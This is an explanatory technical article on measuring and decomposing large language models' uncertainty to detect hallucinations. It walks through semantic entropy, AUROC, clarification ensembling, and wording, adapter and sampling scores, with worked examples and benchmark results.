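# Uncertainty decomposition for detecting and fixing hallucinations in large language models

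## Uncertainty scores and how they are used to catch wrong answers

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes give fluent answers that are factually wrong, which researchers call hallucinations. One way to catch them is to compute a score for how unsure the model is and treat answers with high scores as suspect. A system can then withhold those answers, pass them to a person or check them against a search engine. Most methods produce a single score per question. Uncertainty decomposition produces several, each meant to point to a cause: a question that has more than one reading, a fact the model lacks, or an unlucky random draw while the model was writing. Researchers hope that knowing the cause will help them choose which repair to try.

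"Hallucination" also has stricter senses. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) distinguish claims unsupported by the text supplied with the question from claims unsupported by what the model should have learned in training. Under the first definition, even a true statement can be a hallucination. Most experiments on decomposition use a cruder definition, counting any answer the benchmark marks as incorrect as a hallucination.

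### Answer distributions, temperature and entropy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a distribution over all possible answers to a question, even though there are too many to list.

Decoding is the process of picking tokens from this distribution to produce an answer. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in principle it returns the same answer every time. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. The temperature, T, controls how random the draws are by raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. Lower values favour tokens that were already likely, and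 as T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For answers with probabilities p, it is

H = −Σ p log p

which is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads. A question about who voiced Gomez in Hanna-Barbera's Addams Family cartoons makes a handy example. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, put it to Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. Greedy decoding gave the correct "John Astin" every time, while temperature sampling sometimes gave "Ted Cassidy". Suppose (the figures are invented) that the model puts 0.7 on Astin, 0.2 on Cassidy and 0.1 on some third name. With natural logarithms the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. An even three-way split would give 1.10.

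If we treat each name as one token for simplicity, halving the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 and lowers the entropy to 0.35, even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed. For this reason, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025), the main recent survey of the field, warns that answers may agree at low temperature because of the decoding, and that such agreement is not evidence that they are right.

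### Semantic entropy and two other single scores

Entropy over exact strings makes a model look unsure when it is sure of the answer but varies its phrasing, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different strings. Semantic entropy, now the standard single score, measures the spread over meanings instead. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes the following procedure.

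1. Sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1, changing only the random seed.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one entails the other in the context of the question, and a second language model judges the entailment. An answer that matches no existing group starts a new one.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale so that the groups sum to one, and compute the entropy of the groups.

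For models that do not expose their token probabilities, the share of answers in each group can stand in for the group's probability. This "discrete" version performed about as well. If ten answers about Gomez have ten different wordings, the entropy over strings is log 10, or 2.30, regardless of what they mean. If seven of them name Astin, two name Cassidy and one names somebody else, the discrete semantic entropy is again 0.80.

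Farquhar and colleagues sampled the answer being tested separately from the ten used to compute the score, at temperature 0.1, as an estimate of the model's best attempt. The score therefore describes the question more than any particular answer to it.

The method is sensitive to how answers are grouped. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date. The procedure put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge a more basic limit. The method targets wrong answers that change with the random seed, and does not help with confident errors, which a model repeats consistently.

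Two other single scores are common. Self-consistency is the share of sampled answers that agree with one another or with the answer given. Stated confidence is the probability the model outputs when prompted to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

### How researchers judge a detector

Every test of an uncertainty score relies on labels that mark each answer right or wrong, and these labels can be wrong. Matching strings against a reference answer takes little compute but penalises correct paraphrases. Another language model can handle differences in wording better, but any biases it has affect the labels. Loose string matching can accept wrong answers. Taparia and colleagues accept an answer when its Rouge-L score, a measure of word overlap with the reference, reaches 0.3. Under this rule, "John Cassidy" would count as a correct answer to the Gomez question, because it shares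 one of its two words with "John Astin" and scores 0.5.

Given labels, the usual summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Take five answers with these semantic entropies:

| Answer | Semantic entropy | Label |
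|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | right |
| B | 0.33 | wrong |
| C | 0.50 | right |
| D | 0.80 | right |
| E | 1.28 | wrong |

Pairing each of the two wrong answers with each of the three right ones gives six pairs. E scores higher than all three right answers, so three pairs are in the correct order. B scores higher than only one right answer, A, which adds a fourth. The AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. A tie would count as half a correctly ordered pair. Researchers use the same calculation to test whether a score picks out ambiguous questions, with ambiguous questions in place of wrong answers and clear questions in place of right ones.

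AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration depends on their values. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The expected calibration error groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. For example, if a model answers 60 questions at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, then answers 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right, the gaps are 0.15 and 0, and the error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

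AUROC and calibration error can disagree completely. A model that assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one has an AUROC of 1 but, if it is often wrong, terrible calibration. If a model always gives its own average accuracy as its confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but the score can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Entropy is not a probability and can exceed one, so it has to be converted to a confidence before its calibration error means much, and the result then depends on the conversion as well as the score.

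### How well single scores work

In the original experiments, which used models of the Llama 2 generation, semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. Kang and colleagues compared a wider range of scores on two models from 2024, using trivia questions from TriviaQA and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The table gives AUROC for semantic entropy, stated confidence and LARS, a small model trained on labelled answers to predict correctness from token probabilities.

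| Score | TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.813 | 0.699 | 0.735 |
| Stated confidence | 0.759 | 0.836 | 0.579 | 0.652 |
| LARS | 0.861 | 0.852 | 0.834 | 0.840 |

Semantic entropy works reasonably well on trivia but less well on mathematics. The model's stated confidence beats it in one of four comparisons. Labelled training data improves detection, so a method that splits uncertainty into parts should be compared with the best single score available, not just the most familiar one.

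Agnimo and colleagues got less encouraging results when they ran 46 scores on four hallucination tasks. The link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak, and the ranking of the scores changed from task to task. They had to use three models from 2023 because of the human annotations in one of the datasets, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer systems.

### Three suspected causes, three proposed fixes

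Taparia and colleagues argue that a single uncertainty score can rank answers but can't be used to decide how to fix a bad one. They name three sources of uncertainty and match each to an intervention. If the question is ambiguous, the system should ask the user to clarify. If the model lacks the knowledge, it should retrieve outside information or be trained on more data. If the uncertainty comes from random sampling, the operator should change the sampling strategy, as in the Gomez case, where greedy decoding was enough.

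Diagnosing the cause of a wrong answer is harder than this list suggests. Asked for Walter Matthau's first movie, Gemma 3 27B consistently answered "The Gangster", where the reference answer is "The Kentuckian". The model may lack the fact, or the question may be ambiguous, since "first movie" could mean his first credited role or his earliest appearance on screen. The output looks the same in both cases, but only an ambiguous question calls for a clarifying question.

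A model's answers can also vary when all of them are correct. For example, a model asked to name an animal that lives in the desert may give a different correct answer each time. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) included this case in a controlled test of 16 single uncertainty scores on five models. The dataset has 539 questions, each in three versions: one with a single correct answer, one for which any of several answers is correct, and one missing a detail needed to answer it. For the third version, the grader accepted only a request for clarification.

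For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.921 on the single-answer questions, against 0.731 for semantic entropy. Adding the ambiguous questions lowered these to 0.662 for stated confidence and 0.715 for semantic entropy. On the questions with several valid answers, they were 0.625 and 0.620. The paper attributes this to ambiguity and multiple valid answers pushing scores in opposite directions. Several valid answers spread the probability out, so correct replies look uncertain. The model often settles on one reading of an ambiguous question and repeats it, which makes the reply look confident.

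The 0.921 deserves some caution because GPT-4.1 got only 28 of the 539 single-answer questions wrong. The direction of the effect seems more reliable because it also appeared on the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. These models do not expose token probabilities, but all five text-only scores performed worse on them once the test included ambiguous or many-answer questions.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

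Much of the literature divides uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic, older terms from statistics and engineering. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, and more training data cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data or a better model can reduce it. Under one popular definition, the two add up to the total uncertainty, which is the entropy of the model's distribution over answers.

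Papers use these terms differently. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies the uncertainty from an ambiguous prompt as aleatoric, because even a perfect model could not resolve it. But a chatbot can ask a follow-up question. For example, "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" has different answers in different countries, and the chatbot can ask which country the user means. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) uses this kind of case to argue that the same uncertainty is irreducible given only the text so far, but reducible if you count the rest of the conversation.

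Researchers define epistemic uncertainty in different ways. Suppose a learner has narrowed its beliefs about a coin to two hypotheses, that it always lands heads or that it always lands tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if defined by how many hypotheses remain.

Ambiguity uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that a method attributes to a question having several readings. Knowledge uncertainty is the part it attributes to missing facts or skills. Decoding uncertainty is the variation between repeated samples from one model on the same prompt. These attributions can be wrong, so a score labeled knowledge uncertainty may not track what the model knows.

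### Three claims that need separate tests

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) divides work on uncertainty into attributing it to sources, quantifying the effects of those sources, and using the results to make decisions. Arguments for decomposition tend to conflate these tasks, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

A valid ambiguity score should rise when an experimenter makes a question ambiguous and stay the same when the question is merely obscure. Even outside language models, there is reason to doubt that uncertainty scores separate causes this way. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and others in which supposedly separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Estimates this closely correlated could both be good at flagging mistakes without doing much to help identify the cause.

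AUROC can test the separate claim that decomposing uncertainty improves detection. If the claim is true, the components, alone or combined, should distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than a strong single score computed on the same answers. This result would not show that each component measures the kind of uncertainty it is named after. A component can also measure its kind of uncertainty correctly and still detect wrong answers poorly, because a model may answer an ambiguous question in the sense the user intended.

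The practical claim is that choosing a fix based on the diagnosed source of uncertainty repairs more errors than a simpler policy would. Testing this requires a comparison with a policy such as retrieving documents for every question, or for every question with a high score on a single uncertainty measure. If the retrieved documents happen to cover both readings of an ambiguous question, retrieval would fix many errors caused by ambiguity as well as those caused by missing knowledge. Even a perfectly accurate diagnosis might then add little beyond avoiding unnecessary retrievals.

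## Separating ambiguity from the rest by clarifying the question

Many methods that try to separate ambiguity from missing knowledge build on input clarification ensembling, which Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. The method resolves a question's ambiguity in several ways and checks whether the answers change. If they do, at least part of the uncertainty came from the question. If the model is just as unsure after every clarification, the uncertainty has some other cause.

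### The procedure

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one.

1. A language model acting as the clarifier writes several clarifications, each fixing one reading, such as "in the 1967 film" and "in the 2016 film". If it finds no ambiguity, it leaves the question as it is.
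2. The model under test answers each clarified question ten times at temperature 0.5.
3. A language model groups the answers by meaning, much as in semantic entropy, which gives one distribution per clarification.
4. Averaging these distributions gives a pooled distribution, whose entropy is the total uncertainty.
5. Subtracting the average entropy of the separate distributions from the total leaves the ambiguity uncertainty.

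With Y for the answer and C for the clarification, the split is

H(Y) = I(Y; C) + average over C of H(Y | C)

The first term on the right, the mutual information, is how much knowing the clarification reduces uncertainty about the answer on average. The equation follows from the definition of mutual information, so it holds for any model and any set of clarifications, including useless ones. Only experiments can show whether the first term measures ambiguity.

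The total uncertainty is the entropy of the pooled answers, which can differ from the entropy of the answers to the original question. If a model always replies "Scarlett Johansson" to the original question, its answers have a semantic entropy of zero. If it can also answer for the 1967 film, clarifying the question produces a second answer and the pooled entropy rises. The method may therefore detect an ambiguous question even when the model answers the original under only one reading.

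### Three cases with the same total

Suppose there are two clarifications, one for each film, and the model always answers with one of the two names above. The figures are invented, and the entropies use natural logarithms.

| What the model knows | Holloway/Johansson, 1967 film | Holloway/Johansson, 2016 film | Total | Ambiguity | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers | 100/0 | 0/100 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
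| The two names, but not which goes with which film | 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both answers, imperfectly | 90/10 | 10/90 | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.325 |

In every row the pooled answers split evenly, so the total entropy is log 2, or 0.693, and any score computed only from the pooled answers would be the same for every row. In the last row, each clarified question has an entropy of −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.325. The remaining 0.368 comes from the choice of clarification.

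The question is equally ambiguous in all three rows, yet the ambiguity score falls as the model's knowledge decreases. So the score measures how much the ambiguity affects this model's answers. If the model has information only about the 1967 film and answers "Sterling Holloway" under both clarifications, every term is zero, even though the question is ambiguous and one of the answers is wrong.

The ambiguity score also depends on which clarifications the clarifier writes. If it writes three for the 1967 film and one for the 2016 film, a model that answers correctly for both films gets a pooled split of 75/25 and an ambiguity score of 0.562, instead of the 0.693 that an even split would give.

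Small samples can also distort the split. If a model guesses a new date every time it answers an obscure question, and the question has two clarifications that make no real difference, ten answers to each clarification could give 20 different dates. The total would be log 20 (3.00), the average after clarification would be log 10 (2.30), and the ambiguity score would be 0.693, the same as for the model that knew both films. Real guesses usually repeat, especially at temperature 0.5, so the effect would normally be smaller, but it always makes missing knowledge look like ambiguity.

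### The same equation with the labels swapped

Hou and colleagues adapted the split from deep ensembles, an older technique in which researchers train several copies of a network from different random starting points and compare their predictions. Writing θ for the parameters of a copy, the equation is

H(Y) = I(Y; θ) + average over θ of H(Y | θ)

It has the same form, but the labels trade places.

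| Method | What varies | Disagreement term, I | Average entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | The trained model | Knowledge (epistemic) | Randomness and ambiguity (aleatoric) |
| Clarification ensembling | The clarification | Ambiguity (aleatoric) | Knowledge (epistemic) |

Training pushes each copy of the network towards the true distribution of answers. When the copies have learned it, they agree, and any remaining uncertainty comes from the question. Otherwise, they tend to be wrong in different ways, so their disagreement is a sign of missing knowledge. Clarification instead keeps one model's knowledge fixed and removes ambiguity from the question, so disagreement between the model's answers to different clarifications is a sign of ambiguity.

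Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* that the same kind of split works for any concave measure of uncertainty and any conditioning variable. Either set of labels therefore has to be justified by an argument about how changing that variable affects the answers, because the mathematics doesn't determine what the terms should be called.

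Training several large language models is usually too expensive, and outsiders can't retrain a commercial model. Hou and colleagues instead kept one model and varied the worked examples in its prompt. The resulting aleatoric score averaged 0.13 on both ambiguous and clear questions.

### AmbigQA and AmbigInst

To test the ambiguity score, researchers need questions that people have already labeled as ambiguous or clear. The usual source is *AmbigQA*, by Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), which covers 14,042 questions typed into Google. Crowdworkers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question and, where they found more than one, minimally edited the question to fit each one. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had more than one answer.

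In a sample of 100 items, the most common ambiguity was over which event the question meant (39%). For example, a question about Meredith and Derek's wedding in the television series Grey's Anatomy could refer to their informal marriage in season 5 or their legal one in season 7. Other questions were unclear about which person was meant or what to count. Many of these ambiguities only become apparent after reading the relevant Wikipedia pages, and people miss them too. When two workers annotated the same question independently, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) between their answers was only 60.8 out of 100. After another worker checked the annotations, agreement with the researchers on a sample of 50 was 89.0.

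Hou and colleagues built a second dataset, AmbigInst, whose ambiguities are easier to spot. It has 15 ambiguous instructions, such as sorting names alphabetically without saying whether to use first names or surnames, and 10 clear ones. Each comes with about 15 inputs, for 364 in total. ChatGPT wrote the ambiguous instructions, their clarifications and the inputs, and the researchers removed inputs for which every clarification led to the same answer. The clear instructions come from an existing dataset. With only 25 instructions, some of the measured difference between ambiguous and clear items could reflect the choice of tasks.

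### How well the score detects ambiguity

The table gives AUROC for picking out ambiguous items, with GPT-3.5 as the answering model. The test used 200 questions from AmbigQA and all of AmbigInst.

| Score | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Model's stated probability that the item is ambiguous | 0.550 | 0.579 |
| Clarification ensembling, Llama 3 8B clarifier trained on AmbigQA | 0.671 | not tested |
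| Clarification ensembling, GPT clarifier | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| Clarification ensembling, the datasets' own clarifications | 0.898 | 0.967 |

Semantic entropy is barely better than guessing on AmbigQA, and clarification ensembling clearly beats it on both datasets. With 200 questions, an AUROC near 0.7 has a margin of error of roughly 0.07, so the ranking of the two clarifiers is uncertain.

The last row replaces the clarifier's output with the dataset's own clarifications, which people wrote for AmbigQA and ChatGPT wrote for AmbigInst. This raises the average ambiguity score of ambiguous questions on AmbigQA from 0.67 to 1.52. The answering model stays the same, so most of the shortfall seems to come from the clarifier, which often misses the readings that matter. This fits the smaller gap on AmbigInst, where the readings are easier to think of.

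But the 0.898 probably overstates what a better clarifier could achieve. AmbigQA labels a question ambiguous because its annotators found several readings with different answers, so giving the method those readings also gives it much of the information behind the label.

### Later tests

Two groups have since rerun the method as a baseline for their own methods. Walha and colleagues used GPT-4o as the clarifier and two newer models to answer. Their method, Spectral Uncertainty, replaces the answer groups with a continuous measure of similarity. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, used GPT-4 throughout for the AmbigQA figures below.

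| Test | Answering model | AmbigQA, clarification | AmbigQA, semantic entropy | AmbigInst, clarification | AmbigInst, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 0.717 | 0.549 | 0.813 | 0.660 |
| Walha and colleagues | Phi-4 14B | 0.635 | 0.533 | 0.717 | 0.606 |
| Walha and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.595 | 0.461 | 0.697 | 0.559 |
| Lee, Yoon and Lee | GPT-4 | 0.607 | 0.572 | not tested | not tested |

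Clarification still beats semantic entropy in every row, but none of the later runs comes close to the original figures. Differences in set-up may explain some of the gap. The original work gave its GPT-4 clarifier the 16 questions most similar to each test question as worked examples, while Lee, Yoon and Lee gave theirs three fixed examples and drew only five answers per clarification. They got between 0.617 and 0.646 on AmbigQA with newer answering models (GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models), so even with better models the results remain below the original figures.

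Semantic entropy is also a weak baseline in this test. In the GPT-4 run, simply measuring how often repeated samples matched the model's greedy answer gave an AUROC of 0.609, against 0.607 for clarification ensembling. On AmbiEnt, a set of sentence pairs whose logical relation can depend on interpretation, clarification ensembling scored 0.554 with GPT-5.4-mini, slightly below semantic entropy.

The method is also slow. Walha and colleagues measured about 140 seconds per AmbigQA question with Phi-4, compared with 4 seconds for semantic entropy. But extra answers alone don't explain the method's better detection. When they raised the number of answers used for semantic entropy from 10 to 57, its AUROC only rose from 0.533 to 0.550.

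### Errors in the labels

Some of the disappointing results on AmbigQA may be due to problems with the dataset. Tang and colleagues say a valid clarification must leave only one correct answer, which must also be a correct answer to the original question. Two clarifications that lead to the same answer count as the same reading.

AmbigQA often breaks these rules. It marks "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" as ambiguous because annotators wrote separate versions for 2014, 2016 and 2017, which changes the question instead of clarifying it. "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" is marked ambiguous because annotators split it into its two parts. Other entries omit valid readings or give wrong answers. Scoring a clarifier against AmbigQA would therefore reward it for repeating the annotators' mistakes and penalize it for correctly leaving the iPhone question alone.

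Different answers to a question can also all be correct. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under one reading. By this test, 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous are clear. One asks where the oldest bristlecone pine is, and the recorded answers name a peak, a state and a country, which all describe the same location.

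Tang and colleagues also argue that ambiguity should depend on the model. A model that can answer about only one of the two Jungle Book films has no second answer to choose from. They therefore relabelled the questions, counting one as ambiguous for a given model only if that model could reliably answer at least two of its readings. Most of the existing scores they tried, including clarification ensembling, did little better than guessing on these labels. The result for clarification ensembling is a little surprising, since its score should already fall when a model can't answer the different readings.

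### Do the clarifications cover the right answers?

In the first of two further checks on the clarifier, Hou and colleagues clarified the questions and then put the clarified versions through the whole procedure again. The ambiguity score dropped sharply in the second round, as it should. Because the same prompt generated the clarifications both times, this mostly shows that the clarifier finds little more to clarify in its own output. It could still have missed a possible reading of a question in both rounds.

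The second test measured recall. The researchers picked one annotated answer to an ambiguous question as the one a user wanted, then checked whether it appeared among the answers to the clarified questions. Recall rose as they allowed more clarifications and beat answering the original question directly, with a bigger improvement on AmbigInst than on AmbigQA. The number of clarifications matters because a user would have to choose from the list, a choice the test simulated without real users.

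More clarifications also produce more answers, which could raise recall on its own. A comparison by Tang and colleagues suggests that this isn't the only reason clarifications help. On their corrected set of 100 mostly AmbigQA questions, they measured how many of the valid answers known to GPT-5.5 each method recovered. Sampling 50 answers to the original question recovered 58% on average, while an adapted version of clarification ensembling recovered 85%. The gap was smaller with weaker models. With GPT-5.4-mini, the adapted method recovered 76% and repeated sampling 67%. They tuned the adapted method's cut-off for each model and dataset, which helps it somewhat. Still, clarifications seem good at bringing out answers that repeated sampling misses, even where the mutual information computed from them detects ambiguity poorly.

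### Detecting wrong answers

Hou and colleagues also tested whether the method detects mistakes on 200 questions each from Natural Questions (the collection of Google queries AmbigQA drew its questions from) and GSM8K. The table gives AUROC for the method's total uncertainty and three alternatives.

| Score | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.638 | 0.882 |
| Stated confidence | 0.704 | 0.581 |
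| Ensemble over prompt examples | 0.697 | 0.883 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.723 | 0.897 |

The lead over semantic entropy is noticeable on Natural Questions, but the lead over the best alternative is about 0.02 there and 0.01 on GSM8K, which is too small to be meaningful with 200 questions. The test also uses only total uncertainty, so it can't show whether splitting the uncertainty helps.

These runs also did not use clarifications. The prompt told the model to rephrase each question while keeping its meaning, so the disagreement term would measure sensitivity to wording, which paraphrase-based methods measure on purpose. In practice, though, a rephrasing can act as a clarification by picking one reading of an ambiguous question. One GSM8K problem lists 6 hours of boating, 3 of swimming and 6 of watching shows, followed by "This was 30% of the time he spent". The solver must find how long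 sightseeing took if it was 40% of the time. The answer is 8 hours if "this" means only the shows, and 20 hours, the official solution, if it means all three activities.

### What the remainder contains

The average entropy after clarification estimates knowledge uncertainty only if ambiguity is the sole source of irreducible uncertainty. Hou and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that it departs from the traditional meaning of epistemic uncertainty. They focus on the ambiguity term, and none of their experiments tests the remaining entropy on its own. Later work often keeps a version of the assumption. Lee, Yoon and Lee assume only that ambiguity is the primary source, and *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), on medical questions, also treats aleatoric uncertainty as ambiguity in the input.

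The assumption fails in ordinary cases. Clear questions with many correct answers, like the one about desert animals, leave a large remainder. So does asking how a fair coin will land. Raising the temperature also increases the remainder, so decoding uncertainty is mislabeled as knowledge uncertainty.

Ambiguity that the clarifier misses has the same effect. The first Harry Potter film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in British and American cinemas on 16 November. A clarification that specifies only the United Kingdom leaves both dates open. If the model's answers split between them, the method counts the spread as missing knowledge, although the model has learned both dates. Given how much the scores improved with human-written clarifications, the clarifier probably misses ambiguity often.

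The calculation can also miss a model's lack of knowledge entirely. Clarifiers sometimes produce readings that make no sense, so Hou and colleagues discard any clarification for which the model always replies that it doesn't know. If a model answers the Jungle Book question correctly for the 1967 film but always replies that it doesn't know for the 2016 one, only the first reading is kept, and both the ambiguity score and the remainder are zero.

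## Varying the wording, the model and the sampling one at a time

Clarification ensembling changes what a question means and checks how the answers change. Taparia and colleagues keep the meaning fixed and vary the wording of the question, the model's weights and the random draw, one at a time. They treat disagreement in each case as a sign of a different cause. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three factors to classify uncertainty methods.

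### Three sets of five answers

For each question, the researchers collect three sets of five answers and compute the semantic entropy of each set.

| Score | What varies | How the model answers | What the score is meant to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Five paraphrases of the question | Greedy decoding | Ambiguity in the question |
| Adapters | Five fine-tuned versions of the model | Greedy decoding | Gaps in knowledge |
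| Sampling | Five random seeds | Sampling at temperature 0.7 | Randomness in decoding |

GPT-5-nano writes the paraphrases, with instructions to change the structure and words of each question but preserve its meaning and context. The model versions come from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them, called an adapter. All five adapters are trained on the same questions from the benchmark's training set, but with different random seeds.

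The entropy of five answers is zero if they all agree and log 5, or 1.61, if they all differ (assuming equal weights). If three of the five answers to the Gomez question name John Astin and two name Ted Cassidy, the sampling score is 0.67. The score is zero for the question about Walter Matthau's first movie, because Gemma repeats the same wrong answer.

### Why the scores don't add up

Clarification ensembling computes both of its components from one pooled set of answers, so they must add up to the entropy of that set. Here each score comes from a separate set of answers, so the scores have no common total. Taparia and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their framework as a diagnostic tool, not a way of dividing up a total.

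A single cause can also raise all three scores. Suppose a model gives Astin a probability of 51% and Cassidy 49%. A slight rewording or a slightly different adapter could change which name greedy decoding picks, and random draws would split almost evenly. If every set of answers splits three to two, each score is 0.67 and they sum to 2.02, even though the entropy of a distribution over two names can't exceed log 2, or 0.69.

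The next table shows this case alongside three others, with invented figures.

| What the model does | Wording | Adapters | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is nearly tied between two answers | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gives a confident answer that depends on the wording | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks the same reading of an ambiguous question | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always repeats the same false claim | 0 | 0 | 0 |

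The last two cases need different fixes, but we can't use the scores to distinguish them from each other or from one where the model knows the right answer.

An additive version is possible. With Y for the answer, X for the paraphrase and θ for the adapter, the total splits as

H(Y) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; θ | X) + H(Y | X, θ)

The first term on the right is the information that the wording gives about the answer. The second is the information that the adapter adds once the wording is known, and the last is the remaining randomness. Estimating these terms with five paraphrases, five adapters and five random draws from each combination would take 125 answers per question instead of 15. The split also depends on whether the wording or the adapter comes first. Starting with the adapter gives the same total, but the wording's share is the same or larger if paraphrases and adapters are chosen independently.

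Greedy decoding can also exaggerate the effect of wording. If one wording gives a 51/49 split between two names and another gives 49/51, the wording carries almost no information about a randomly drawn answer (the mutual information is 0.0002). But the greedy answer flips, so an even mix of the two wordings gives a score of 0.69. A high wording score may therefore only mean that the model was nearly undecided. The score would then be useful for predicting errors but would not measure ambiguity.

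### How well the scores detect wrong answers

The table gives AUROC for each score.

| Dataset | Model | Wording | Adapters | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

The sampling score is ordinary semantic entropy, so it also serves as the single-score baseline. On TriviaQA, it does slightly better than the wording score for Llama but clearly worse for Gemma. The Gemma result suggests that rewording can catch errors that repeated sampling misses. But the baseline is weak, because it uses five draws at temperature 0.7 where the original method used ten at temperature 1. A fairer comparison would give the baseline as many answers as the three scores use together.

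Taparia and colleagues also compared the wording and sampling scores on smaller Gemma 3 models. The sampling score worked better on the 1B model and the wording score on the 12B and 27B models, though neither improved steadily with size. They conclude that sensitivity to phrasing becomes a more prominent cause of failure as models grow. AUROC can't show this because it measures how well a score ranks right and wrong answers, not how many errors a cause produces. For the nearly tied model above, the wording score could predict errors very well even if every error came from missing knowledge.

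They also found that random sampling detects errors better than greedy decoding or beam search. Beam search is a deterministic method that tracks several candidate answers and returns the most probable. For greedy decoding, the result follows from the setup, because five greedy runs on the same prompt give the same answer. Every question therefore has an entropy of zero, and the AUROC is 0.5.

The researchers then sorted TriviaQA questions into low, moderate and high groups on each of the two scores, giving a grid of nine cells. The share of wrong answers was 0.17 where both scores were low and 0.83 where both were high. The scores clearly contain information about errors, but even when both are low, about one answer in six is a confident error. The grid doesn't show that the scores measure different things, because two noisy measurements of the same uncertainty would also produce this pattern.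 More random draws might separate the questions equally well.

### Did the adapters disagree enough?

On TriviaQA, the adapter score was no better than guessing for either model. The simplest explanation is that the five adapters almost always gave the same answer. If they always agreed, the AUROC would be exactly 0.5, as it is for greedy decoding.

The training set-up makes this plausible. Each adapter has rank 8, which limits the correction to a product of two very narrow matrices, and it changes only part of the model's attention layers. Training is a single pass through the data at a low learning rate. Different seeds change the starting values and the order of the examples, but all five adapters share a base model and whatever it learned in pre-training, unlike the networks in a deep ensemble. If the base model has learned that Matthau's first film was "The Gangster", five short training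 runs on other trivia questions are unlikely to produce five different answers.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports the same problem in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Ordinary LoRA ensembles gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates, and the researchers suspected that the adapters were too similar. They added a term to the training objective that rewards differences between adapters.

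*POETS* (2026) trains ensembles by reinforcement learning. Raising the adapter rank from 16 to 256 consistently increased the differences between members, and giving each member its own random weighting of the training examples was also important. Taparia and colleagues used a rank below 16 and trained every adapter on the same data.

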